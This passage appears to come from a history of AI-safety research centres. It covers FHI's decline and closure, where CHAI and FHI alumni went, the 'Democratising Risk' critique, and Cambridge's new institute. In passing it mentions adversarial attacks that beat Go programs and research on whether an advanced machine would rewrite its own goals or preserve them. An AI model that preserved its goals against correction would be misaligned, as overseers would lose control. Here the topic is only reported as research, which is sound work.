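The controls may also have hidden some of the models' ability. A model that turned halfway round in one command could miss food beside it, and models often rolled just past their target. Animal psychologists have had similar problems. According to *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025), some early experiments obscured dogs' ability to keep track of hidden objects, which later studies with several independent measures suggest they have. A failure can mean that the ability is missing or that the test is badly designed, and it usually takes several different tests to tell which.

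### "Democratising Risk"

Meanwhile, CSER was moving away from studying dangers one at a time. According to its account of its 2021 anniversary panel, Ó hÉigeartaigh said researchers should ask how climate change might make societies more vulnerable to other disasters, rather than how it could kill everyone. Luke Kemp, who studied climate change and societal collapse at CSER, shared this interest in vulnerability. In December 2021, he and Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of their own field.

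Cremer and Kemp argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated research on existential risk. This approach combined three beliefs: that people should use technology to transcend human biology, that the best future contains the greatest total wellbeing, and that effects on the distant future matter most in present decisions. Few people hold all three. Cremer and Kemp thought these beliefs had shaped even the definition of existential risk. Under Bostrom's definition, a society that lived well for a million years but permanently gave up advanced technology could count as an existential catastrophe.

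Cremer and Kemp also feared that the approach could justify dangerous policies. Bostrom had discussed near-total surveillance as a way to stop individuals from using a future, easily made weapon of mass destruction. He presented it as a response to a possible situation and acknowledged its dangers, but a government might be less careful. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from which future is best. They also called for better methods of risk assessment, a more varied field and more public say over policy.

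Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for the movement that supplied much of the field's money, that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over the paper and that some colleagues had urged them not to publish it. She also wrote that some senior researchers had told them privately that people who criticised leading figures could lose their funding. Readers could not check these conversations, but the field depended on a few donors, so a researcher could reasonably fear offending them even if no donor had ever threatened anyone.

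Some readers on the forum replied that reviewers might have disliked the paper because they found its arguments weak. Others objected that it tied concern about extinction too closely to one philosophy. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* also appeals to duties to past generations and to the people now alive, who would all die in an extinction. These appeals are a good defence of studying extinction, but a weaker defence of definitions that treat the loss of a technological future as equally grave.

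Democracy would also leave some difficulties. Voters may care little about people who do not yet exist, and a vote cannot establish how likely an engineered pandemic is. A vote can help decide how much freedom or money people should give up to prevent one, which was closer to Cremer and Kemp's concern. Their worry about donors looked better founded in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and effective altruism lost a major new source of money.

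### Traces in official documents

CFI sent evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI, which reported in April 2018. The committee proposed a code of five broad principles, much like the lists that Whittlestone and her colleagues criticised the next year. Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, sat on another Lords committee, whose December 2021 report urged the government to prepare better for extreme risks. CSER's concerns clearly reached that committee, but largely because Rees was a member.

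CSER also drew attention to the British government's review of the economics of biodiversity. Partha Dasgupta, who wrote it, chaired the centre's management committee. He had been a leading environmental economist for decades before CSER existed, so the review is weak evidence of the centre's influence.

The work on principles had a clearer route into later research through the Nuffield Foundation, which commissioned the longer report and had set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 to study the social effects of data and AI. The appeal against talk of an AI race had less success, at least in Washington, where the White House titled its July 2025 national AI plan *Winning the Race*.

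## Where the researchers went, 2017–2026

In September 2026 CHAI's alumni list included 15 former doctoral students. Five worked at AI companies, five at AI safety non-profits, three at universities, two at other companies and none in government. FHI's final report has no such list, so its alumni are easier to trace individually than to count, as are the first researchers at the two Cambridge centres.

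### CHAI's doctoral students

CHAI's *Our People* gives these posts:

| Destination | Former doctoral students | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Michael Dennis and Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) | 5 |
| Non-profits | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS) | 5 |
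| Universities | Jaime Fisac (Princeton), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) | 3 |
| Other companies | Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise) | 2 |
| Government | None | 0 |

The list is incomplete and partly out of date. It leaves out Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. It still places Kurutach at Cruise, a maker of driverless cars, although General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024. Chan appears among the alumni even though his entry describes his doctorate as unfinished. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) put the number of doctoral students at roughly 25. If each takes five or six years, four or five should leave every year, so 15 in a decade is probably too few.

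CHAI's older reports list people's first jobs after leaving, which were more often academic. Between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, five doctoral graduates went to DeepMind, MIT, Cornell Tech, Stanford and Cruise. Russell counted Karthika Mohan as a sixth, but she had been a postdoctoral researcher. In the year to April 2023, Russell reported four more graduates, who went to DeepMind, FAR AI, Carnegie Mellon and another research group at Berkeley. Five of the nine went to universities, but two of them, Gilbert and Gates, held temporary posts and later left for a company and a non-profit. The two most recent leavers on the alumni list, Toyer and Watkins, finished in 2024 and joined OpenAI.

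Shah is the simplest example of a researcher who moved to a company. CHAI (2020) announced that he would join DeepMind as a research scientist, and he later worked on its technical safety team for artificial general intelligence. As a student, he had emailed his colleagues summaries of new research. In April 2018 he made them public as the Alignment Newsletter, according to Timelines.

Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of CHAI's papers on assistance games and the off switch, became an assistant professor at MIT in July 2021. ERA's *2024 Mentors* lists one of his doctoral students, Stephen Casper, who had earlier worked with CHAI.

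Gleave co-founded and runs FAR AI, which he describes in a profile published by the Foresight Institute as a non-profit that develops new research agendas in alignment. His doctoral research had shown that one AI player can defeat another by behaving in a seemingly random way. Gleave and colleagues at CHAI and elsewhere later used this kind of attack against programs that play Go better than any human. They won with a strategy that Russell called "silly" and that no human player would fall for. The result matters for safety because it shows that a system can be better than people on average and still have a flaw that ordinary use does not reveal.

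Among the other non-profits, METR tests what language models can do, and MATS trains people new to AI safety research. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which combines research with public campaigning. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

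### FHI's governance group

Sandberg includes a photograph from the 2017 launch of FHI's governance programme and names the nine people in it. Five of them went on to very different jobs:

- **Allan Dafoe**, who led the programme, moved to DeepMind in 2021 and later directed its work on frontier safety and governance.
- **Jade Leung** worked on governance at OpenAI, then became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI.
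- **Ben Garfinkel** became director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the non-profit that grew out of the programme.
- **Baobao Zhang** became a professor of political science at Syracuse University.
- **Carrick Flynn** ran for the US Congress in Oregon in 2022 and lost the Democratic primary.

Bostrom stayed at FHI until it closed, and Tanya Singh left in June 2022. The others in the photograph were Roxanne Heston and Laura Pomarius. The photograph does not show all the staff: it omits Miles Brundage, who joined OpenAI in 2018, and Jeffrey Ding, who became a professor at George Washington University.

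Even so, a researcher's first job can be a poor guide to their later career. Leung, for example, would have been counted as working at a company in 2022 and in government in 2024.

### FHI's technical researchers and scholars

Jan Leike had perhaps the greatest technical influence of any former FHI researcher. After leaving, he helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method companies adopted to train chatbots. He led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, where he was working in November 2024, according to Ough.

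Owain Evans came to Oxford after a philosophy doctorate at MIT. The MIT Probabilistic Computing Project's *Former Members* lists him as leaving for a postdoctoral fellowship in 2015. At FHI, he and two research scholars helped create a test of whether language models' answers are true. Ough reports that major developers still use it. Evans later founded Truthful AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley.

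By late 2024 their senior colleagues had also dispersed. Stuart Armstrong was chief mathematician of a start-up he had co-founded to build fundamentally safe AI. Toby Ord worked on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, and Eric Drexler continued to work on governance and strategy. Sandberg had joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Daniel Dewey had left years earlier for Open Philanthropy. Of these seven people, one worked for a large AI developer.

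These are the best-known names, and the scholars and doctoral students are harder to trace. Sandberg writes that several junior researchers were seconded to government to advise on technology policy, and Ough describes a generation of alumni in companies, think tanks and government agencies, but neither gives a number. Because FHI's contracts were short, most of them would have left within a few years even without the later hiring freeze.

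One intern, Leopold Aschenbrenner, moved far from the institute's original purpose. He wrote a paper with the economist Philip Trammell on how economic growth affects existential risk, and later worked on safety at OpenAI. After OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, he started an investment fund that bets on AI's rapid progress.

### The first Cambridge researchers

CSER's first three postdoctoral researchers remained in universities for some years. Shahar Avin stayed at CSER, and in September 2019 he led a session at FHI that produced *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players explore how competition over AI might develop. Yang Liu moved to CFI, also in Cambridge. Bonnie Wintle returned to Australia and studied the reliability of published research at the University of Melbourne. Adrian Currie, who joined CSER in 2016, became a philosopher of science at the University of Exeter.

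Several early CFI researchers also became university teachers: Karina Vold at Toronto, Rune Nyrup at Aarhus and Kanta Dihal at Imperial College London. Their careers fit Price's plan for CSER's recruits to stay employable in their own disciplines, but showing that they were typical would require a full staff list.

Jess Whittlestone left CFI for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, where she led work on AI policy. She had already helped to write *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. Her co-authors included Ord and Leung, and Haydn Belfield of CSER. The Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned the report favourably in a speech, according to Sandberg. The four researchers came from three of the centres, so the report also shows that the centres' staff continued to work together.

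### What a centre could offer

To work full time on AI safety in 2016, a researcher needed a salary and, if from abroad, usually a visa. Universities could sponsor visas, and American universities are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, which skilled foreign workers commonly use. CHAI's doctoral students included people who had studied in Australia, Britain and the Netherlands.

Some CHAI students had funding that did not come through the centre. Open Philanthropy gave Gleave a fellowship directly and later paid for Milli's postdoctoral research. Cassidy Laidlaw, who led the AssistanceZero experiment, had a fellowship from the US Department of Defense. CHAI supplied the supervisors and the subject, but its budget understates what its students cost, and attributing all their work to CHAI's grants would overstate what those grants paid for.

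A first publication mattered to anyone who wanted a research job later. CHAI's researchers published 54 papers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, and a newcomer could join work already under way. Andrew Garber, for example, finished a statistics degree at Harvard in 2024 and came to CHAI as an intern. His task was to extend the theory of assistance games to cases where the machine and the human know different things, and he became the lead author of the resulting paper on the off switch.

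People also met future colleagues and supervisors through the centres, often from another centre. Rachel Freedman studied at Oxford as a visiting student and helped run a discussion society that met at FHI, then began a doctorate at CHAI. Michael Cohen did his doctorate at Oxford and became a postdoctoral researcher under Russell. Gleave worked with Leike at DeepMind for a time. When Filan started a podcast about existential risk from AI in December 2020, his first three guests were all from CHAI.

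By the 2020s former students were sending new researchers back to Berkeley. Erdem Biyik, whose doctorate Sadigh supervised at Stanford, came to CHAI as a postdoctoral researcher and left to become a professor at the University of Southern California. Julian Yocum, whom Hadfield-Menell advised at MIT, began a doctorate at CHAI in 2024. These connections made it easier to find a good supervisor, but they also gave an advantage to people who already knew someone at a centre, as critics of the field complained.

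Freedom to choose a subject was probably the hardest of these benefits to find elsewhere. A philosophy department looking for someone to teach ethics had little reason to hire Evans to write programs that infer preferences from behaviour. FHI did not ask him to teach. The same freedom let Gates, who trained in computational cognitive science, plan a change of subject. CHAI (2021) announced that, after leaving Berkeley, Gates would study AI researchers as an anthropologist might study a community.

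This freedom came with lower pay. FHI's salaries had to fit Oxford's pay scales, and Ough writes that some FHI administrators could have earned vast corporate salaries. The gap mattered more as AI companies grew and began to hire for safety work, because researchers could then earn more without leaving the field.

### Would they have entered the field anyway?

The three professors on CHAI's alumni list are the weakest evidence for the centre's effect, because all of them began their doctorates in 2012 or 2013, at least three years before it opened. CHAI gave Hadfield-Menell money and colleagues for work on assistance games that he had already started.

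Some later students, too, had already decided to work on AI safety. Shah joined CHAI in the fourth year of his doctorate because he had become convinced that building safe AI was important. In 2016 Filan was working with researchers outside CHAI on whether an advanced machine might rewrite itself to have easier goals. They found that it would keep its goals only if it could foresee the effects of changing them and judged those effects by its current goals. Steven Wang, a CHAI engineer, became interested in AI safety after reading a career guide by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their work.

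But even once convinced, Shah needed somewhere to work. If Berkeley had had no safety researchers, he would have had to find a supervisor willing to take on a fourth-year student who wanted to leave programming languages for a subject most academics ignored. He might have managed, or he might have finished his original thesis and looked for a safety job afterwards. In the second case, CHAI saved him a few years, which is a smaller effect than bringing him into the field but still useful.

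Surveys of doctoral graduates give a rough idea of what else CHAI's students might have done. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 reported that about 71% of people who had just earned AI doctorates from American and Canadian universities went into industry in 2022, and 20% into universities. Of the 15 people on CHAI's list, seven (47%) worked for companies of any kind, three (20%) for universities and five (33%) for non-profits, which generally hire very few computer scientists.

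This difference suggests that CHAI's students were unusual, but not that CHAI made them so. People who cared about AI safety were more likely to apply, and Russell and his colleagues were more likely to accept them. The figures are also hard to compare because the AI Index records first jobs, while CHAI's list mostly gives later ones. If three of the 15 had chosen differently, the gap would look much larger or smaller.

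A better test would compare people a centre accepted with applicants it narrowly rejected. If most of the rejected applicants also ended up working on AI safety, the centre's places made less difference than its alumni list suggests. None of the four centres appears to have published such a comparison. It would also need to account for timing, because the centres probably mattered most before about 2020. In 2016 a rejected applicant had few other places to go, whereas a few years later she could apply to FAR AI, GovAI or a safety team at an AI company.

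### Training staff for AI companies

Russell and Bostrom had warned about the dangers of highly capable machines, and some of their students and colleagues then went to work for the companies trying to build them. Critics think this shows that the centres failed in their purpose, since donors had paid to train people whom those companies hired.

RLHF is the best example of the problem. Its inventors were working on safety, but it also made language models much more pleasant to use, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. ChatGPT's commercial success then set off what Russell called "a competitive sprint" between companies. Leike and his colleagues may have made each model easier to control but also given companies a reason to build the next one sooner.

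Job descriptions also show that researchers who move to AI companies do not always work on safety. Of the five former CHAI students at AI companies, Shah and Toyer belonged to safety teams. Milli studied how systems such as Twitter's ranking algorithm affect their users. Watkins's entry does not list her team. Dennis worked on programs that automatically create harder and harder training environments for other programs. Such environments can improve safety by making a system more reliable in unfamiliar places, but they can also simply make it more capable.

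Critics also doubt that employees can speak freely. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that they risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. A professor with a permanent post does not face that kind of pressure, though she may depend on the same companies for computing power or grants.

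Defenders reply that safety methods are useless unless somebody applies them to the most advanced systems, which only a few companies have. They also argue that if the centres' alumni had refused to join, the companies would have hired people who knew or cared less about the risks. This argument is strongest for people whose presence changes a decision, and weaker for an extra researcher on a team whose advice the managers ignore.

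Leike's career supports both sides. When he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He had led the company's alignment research and still could not get it the priority he wanted, as the critics would have predicted. But his complaint carried more authority than an academic's would have, because he had worked inside the company. He then joined Anthropic, another developer, so he evidently still thought the work was worth doing at a company.

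The case for training such people is clearer when government jobs are counted too. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and needed staff who understood both advanced models and public policy. Leung had studied governance at FHI and practised it at OpenAI, and few people in the civil service had done either. A strict rule against working for AI companies would have deprived the government of some of that experience. At least for computer scientists, however, moving into government was much less common than joining a company, and CHAI's list includes nobody in government.

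CHAI also lost some of its founders' time. Anca Dragan, who had supervised Shah and Hadfield-Menell, took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024 while keeping her post at Berkeley. Such a move immediately gives a company an experienced researcher, but an academic who spends most of her week there has less time to train students.

Brundage, by contrast, left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years, saying he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. He later founded a non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which argues that outside auditors should check AI companies' safety claims.

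## The decline and closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, 2020–2024

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring staff and raising money. Some of its researchers would have left for AI companies and non-profits anyway, but the institute now struggled to replace them. Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. Press coverage of the closure also recalled the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996. Both scandals broke after FHI had lost much of its staff.

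### The freeze on hiring and fundraising

FHI began 2020 close to its peak of about 40 staff. Its biosafety team noticed the new coronavirus early and told colleagues to prepare to work from home. Researchers then set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project, which advised officials in several governments and, according to Sandberg, reached 10,000 users a day.

Jan Kulveit, who led the forecasting, wanted to expand it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A donor offered to pay, but Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit planned to spend it on outside software engineers. The expansion never happened, and Kulveit began to worry that university paperwork would also be too slow in other emergencies.

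Ough dates the freeze to late 2020 and says it shocked FHI's staff. He attributes it to the university, whereas Sandberg attributes it to the faculty. The freeze covered fundraising, new staff and new research scholars, though FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions for hiring.

FHI's short contracts made the freeze especially damaging. An ordinary department might lose one or two lecturers a year to retirement, but FHI had contracts ending all the time. A three-year contract signed just before the freeze would have run out in late 2023.

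The freeze also made it hard for FHI to spend money it already had, because much of Open Philanthropy's record 2018 grant was for people FHI could no longer appoint. Sandberg does not say how much was left unspent or what happened to it.

In 2021 FHI lost its largest team when the Governance of AI Program left the university and became an independent non-profit. Sandberg says it left to escape restrictions imposed by the faculty's administration. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built up the Research Scholars Programme, resigned that August. By June 2022, when Tanya Singh left, FHI had no more staff than when she arrived in 2017. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator. That year FHI also lost the ability to update its own website.

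### Failed plans for a rescue

FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university did not take this well. Open Philanthropy's support gave FHI some influence, but a university may resent a donor who tries to change how it runs a department.

Cotton-Barratt tried to change FHI from within. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. He shared the letter with colleagues and some of FHI's allies, and someone else passed it to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

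Senior staff also discussed having a chief executive run the institute while Bostrom continued to direct the research. They considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, which are partly independent of the university, or moving to the Faculty of Physics, with which FHI held talks. Another option was to leave Oxford altogether, as the governance team had done. But staff were reluctant to give up the university's name, even though staying meant they could hardly hire anyone.

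In 2021 FHI moved to Trajan House, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar non-profits. The move made it easier to meet people with the same interests. But FHI's staff, as university employees, still had to follow university rules, which banned them from using the building's nap room.

### FTX and the 1996 email

In the summer of 2022, the effective altruism movement seemed to have found an enormous new source of money in Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. He was planning large donations to projects on the long-term future, and some FHI staff travelled to the Bahamas, where he was based. FTX collapsed that November, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had defrauded its customers. The scandal damaged the reputation of the whole movement, including FHI.

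Two months later Bostrom heard that someone was searching the archives of the Extropians, an online transhumanist group, for embarrassing material, so he decided to publish one of his old emails himself. In 1996, aged 23, he had told the group that he liked blunt and offensive ways of stating things he believed to be true. His example was the claim that black people were less intelligent than white people, which he wrote that he believed. He used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the claim. By his own account, he apologised to the group within 24 hours.

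On 9 January 2023 Bostrom (2023) apologised again and called the email "idiotic and offensive". He repudiated it completely and wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care could lead to differences in people's abilities. He took no position on whether genes also contributed to differences between groups, saying that this was not his area of expertise. Émile Torres, who had found the email, and other critics saw the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind concern for the long-term future. Some of FHI's staff also disliked the apology, and one former member called it "insensitive".

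A university spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that Oxford and the faculty were investigating, and condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". The university suspended Bostrom and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. When staff asked about the institute's future, the university refused to discuss it because such matters were for the director.

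On 10 August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He returned to work after seven months in which FHI had no director who could negotiate for it.

### The closure and Oxford's reasons

In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, learned of the closure the following March from a university IT worker who needed him to return his computer. On 16 April FHI's website became a single page with a notice about the closure. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* quotes the notice, which attributes the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Toby Ord organised a farewell at a pub, where he said that FHI's closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that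 it had more than enough causes.

Oxford has said very little in public about the closure. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson called it a "difficult decision" and thanked the research team, but gave no reason. Another statement, in the Oxford Times, said that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It added that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work, but did not explain what was wrong with the existing structure. Ough later sent the university detailed questions and received the same statement.

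Bostrom says the university told him that it did not have the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. But neither the university nor the faculty appears to have published minutes, a review or the terms of the 2020 freeze, so no public document shows who first proposed the freeze, why, or what FHI could have done to end it.

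### Testing the explanations

People have blamed the closure on at least five causes, and the dates rule out some of them as causes of the freeze:

| Explanation | Earliest dated sign | Before the freeze? |
|---|---|---|
| FHI neglected its relations with the university | Ó hÉigeartaigh's time as a manager, 2011–2015 | Yes |
| FHI and the faculty clashed over administration | 2018, when staff say relations worsened | Yes |
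| Philosophers doubted the quality of the work | None | Unknown |
| FTX damaged FHI's reputation | November 2022 | No |
| The email damaged FHI's reputation | January 2023 | No |

FHI's staff mostly blame the administration, and their best-known example of its obstruction is the 308 emails about one small grant. Every former staff member whom Ough interviewed for his 2024 article believed that the freezes were meant to stifle FHI's work. One also recalled that in 2019 the staff listed threats to FHI's survival in a shared document and voted on them, and that many suggested administrative obstruction, including a hiring freeze. If this memory is accurate, the conflict was already serious a year before the freeze began.

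Bostrom thinks the underlying trouble was that the faculty and FHI hired differently. A philosophy faculty may need someone to teach ancient philosophy for 40 years and then a successor to do the same, whereas FHI wanted to change its subjects quickly. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals and FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

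These explanations all come from FHI's side. The faculty chair who took office in 2018 declined to be interviewed, so the faculty's view has to be guessed from its situation. By then most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers, and each new grant, visitor or appointment made work for an office that existed mainly to run a philosophy faculty. The office might well have stopped new grants and appointments simply because it could not keep up. This would fit the reason Bostrom says he heard in 2024.

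Lack of administrative capacity does not explain everything. FHI had a large unspent grant, and it is unclear why it could not use some of it to pay for more administrators. Moving FHI to physics would also have relieved the philosophers of the administrative work. FHI's staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the transfer, and if they were right, the faculty must have had another motive. But the staff have offered no public evidence, and the physicists may have had their own reasons to refuse.

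Sandberg accepts that FHI was partly to blame. He writes that it "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to keep a stable relationship with the faculty, and that it made serious mistakes several times because it misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages. He also thinks FHI partly failed to replace its informal early structure as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to run FHI until 2015, has written that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

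Ough collected examples of what annoyed the university. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. These problems were too minor to close an institute over, but the faculty had little reason to do favours for colleagues who left it to deal with them.

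The Global Priorities Institute, which employed William MacAskill, was in the same faculty, studied some of the same large questions and outlived FHI by more than a year. The faculty's rules alone were therefore not enough to close an institute of this kind. But the Global Priorities Institute produced more conventional academic work, which would have been easier for philosophers to judge and appreciate.

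The philosophers may simply have thought little of FHI's research. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it", but this is a second-hand impression. Carla Zoe Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told him that a good part of the research was low quality and might even have made global risks harder to understand. Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risk at another institute, disagreed with FHI's emphasis on a single runaway machine but credited Bostrom's team with significant research.

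The faculty had hosted FHI's unusual research for 15 years before it imposed the freeze, so doubts about quality do not explain the timing. By then FHI had more researchers, and a larger share of them were not philosophers. The faculty's philosophers may have been willing to put up with a few eccentric colleagues but not to administer several dozen.

The email and the collapse of FTX cannot explain the freeze, the governance team's departure or the loss of staff up to June 2022. They may still have contributed to the closure of an institute that was already shrinking. Any college or faculty that considered taking FHI in 2023 would have had to defend the choice to its members and the press. Bostrom's suspension also prevented him from arguing for FHI during much of its last full year. FTX's collapse removed a possible donor, although it is unclear whether FHI could have accepted Bankman-Fried's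 money during a fundraising freeze.

According to Bostrom, the university says it did not take the email into account. The faculty announced its decision on contracts only a few months after the inquiry ended. It may have waited for the outcome before doing something it already intended to do, or the scandal may have persuaded people who would otherwise have kept FHI going. The published evidence does not settle this, but it suggests that FHI would have been in serious danger without either scandal, since it could not hire freely and its staff had found no other home.

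### What succeeded FHI

GovAI, formerly FHI's governance team, is the institute's most direct successor. It gave up a formal place in the university for the freedom to appoint specialists in fields such as computer security or Chinese politics without philosophers' approval.

Some of FHI's other researchers regrouped at Forethought, a non-profit that studies how the world might change as AI systems become more capable than people. By 2025 its staff included Ord, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar at FHI. Forethought is based in Oxford but has no link to the university. Sandberg could continue to study as wide a range of subjects at the Mimir Center in Stockholm as he had at FHI. Enthusiasts have proposed an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley.

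Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. The lab had entirely new staff and a much stronger interest in classical philosophy than FHI had. The lab's creation is some evidence that the faculty objected to FHI's size, habits or people more than to its subject.

Bostrom left academia and told Ough that he had had his "fill" of it. He became principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a British company formed in August 2023, a few months before the faculty announced the end of FHI's contracts. In 2024 he published *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people might do with their lives if superintelligent AI turned out well. He said his views had not fundamentally changed since *Superintelligence*, although some readers assumed he had become more optimistic.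 He now expects to write shorter works because books take years and he thinks advanced AI may arrive soon.

### Sandberg's advice

Sandberg ends his report with advice for anyone who wants to start another FHI. He thinks founders should first ask which important topics the organisation should work on, and keep those topics central as knowledge changes. His other main recommendations are:

- Find very able people and tolerate eccentric ones.
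- Hire from several disciplines and do not insist on conventional academic credentials.
- Hold few planning meetings, and spend most meetings on ideas.
- Choose administrators who are curious and understand what the research is for.
- Look for money that lasts a long time and comes with few restrictions, even if the sum is smaller.
- Add more structure as the organisation grows.
- Find people who can explain the organisation to the rest of the university.

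FHI's unspent grant only partly supports the advice about money, because the main obstacle to spending it was the faculty's control over hiring, not Open Philanthropy's conditions. Founders inside a university might therefore want a written agreement about appointments and administrative help before accepting a large donation.

Sandberg also recommends short, renewable contracts like FHI's, though a mid-career academic with a permanent post and a family may refuse to apply for one. Short contracts also made FHI easier to close, because the faculty could let the last ones expire without dismissing anyone.

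Sandberg wants a director to protect researchers from university bureaucracy but warns against ignoring university politics. One person may find it hard to do both. Bostrom guarded his time and spent little of it with the philosophy faculty. Cremer told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was good in a philosopher but might not suit the head of an institute that had to survive politically. The plan to appoint a chief executive, which was never carried out, would have split these jobs between two people.

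A colleague whom Sandberg quotes doubts that anyone can copy FHI by following a list, because it depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. The colleague thinks a manager who reproduced only its structure would get nowhere. Sandberg regrets that FHI closed and thinks it could have achieved far more. But he also sees a benefit in its closing before it outlived its purpose, because old organisations can go on using money and people that new ones need.

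## CSER, CFI and CHAI from 2021 to 2026

CSER, CFI and CHAI were all still open in 2026. The two Cambridge centres had become part of a new institute that runs degree courses, while CHAI was still a research group led by Berkeley professors. All three needed new money because each had a large grant due to end between 2024 and 2026.

### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) on 21 November 2023. It brought together CSER, CFI and the newer Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), whose staff build AI systems. One CHIA doctoral student was working on software that lets people with severe disabilities type by moving their eyes. Stephen Cave of CFI became the institute's director. Since 2024 he has shared the job with Anna Korhonen, the computer scientist who directs CHIA, according to Academia Europaea's *Anna Korhonen*.

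It is not clear who first suggested the institute. The University of Cambridge presented it as its own initiative in *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. But CSER described itself as one of the "founding centres" in *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023), and ELLIS Alicante's *Anna Korhonen* names Korhonen as a co-founder. The heads of the centres therefore probably had a large part in creating it.

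The centres kept their names, directors and subjects. CHIA's *Launch of the Institute for Technology and Humanity* describes the institute as a "useful umbrella structure" for centres that would continue their own work. The larger change was that CSER had relied on the humanities centre CRASSH for administration, while ITH has its own manager, who reports to the School of Arts and Humanities, which oversees Cambridge's humanities faculties. In the same few months, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy told FHI's remaining staff that it would not renew their contracts.

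### Three directors in two years

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's interim director until July 2023, when Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took over. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), Tallinn's other foundation, had paid for a five-year post. FLI's *University of Cambridge* (2023) records a grant of $1 million and says that CSER could not have recruited a director without it.

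Connelly argued that secrecy is itself a danger. AI policymakers could learn from the early years of nuclear weapons, but governments still keep much of that history classified. One of his ideas was to use machine learning on a large collection of declassified documents to test whether millions of harmless details can reveal a secret when combined.

He left after about 18 months to run Columbia's AI initiatives. CSER's five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust was also ending, and the centre advertised for a successor on much weaker terms. Its advert, *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), offered a one-year post, full or part time, and allowed secondment from another employer. CSER hoped to make the post permanent if its new master's course succeeded. It also wanted the director to help "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". CSER has not publicly explained what happened to the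 rest of the five years that FLI's money was meant to cover.

S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025. Her page on the Institute for Technology and Humanity's website lists nuclear war, collective action on climate change, and AI's effect on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks among her subjects. She was still director in May 2026.

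CSER's founders had come together because of AI, but its two most recent directors are better known for their work on nuclear weapons, history and politics. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had planned to concentrate on AI governance and safety at CSER, now directs a programme on AI at CFI. Much of Cambridge's work on the long-term risks of AI has moved with him, although Shahar Avin, CSER's first postdoctoral researcher, has stayed at CSER.

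### Master's courses and teaching posts

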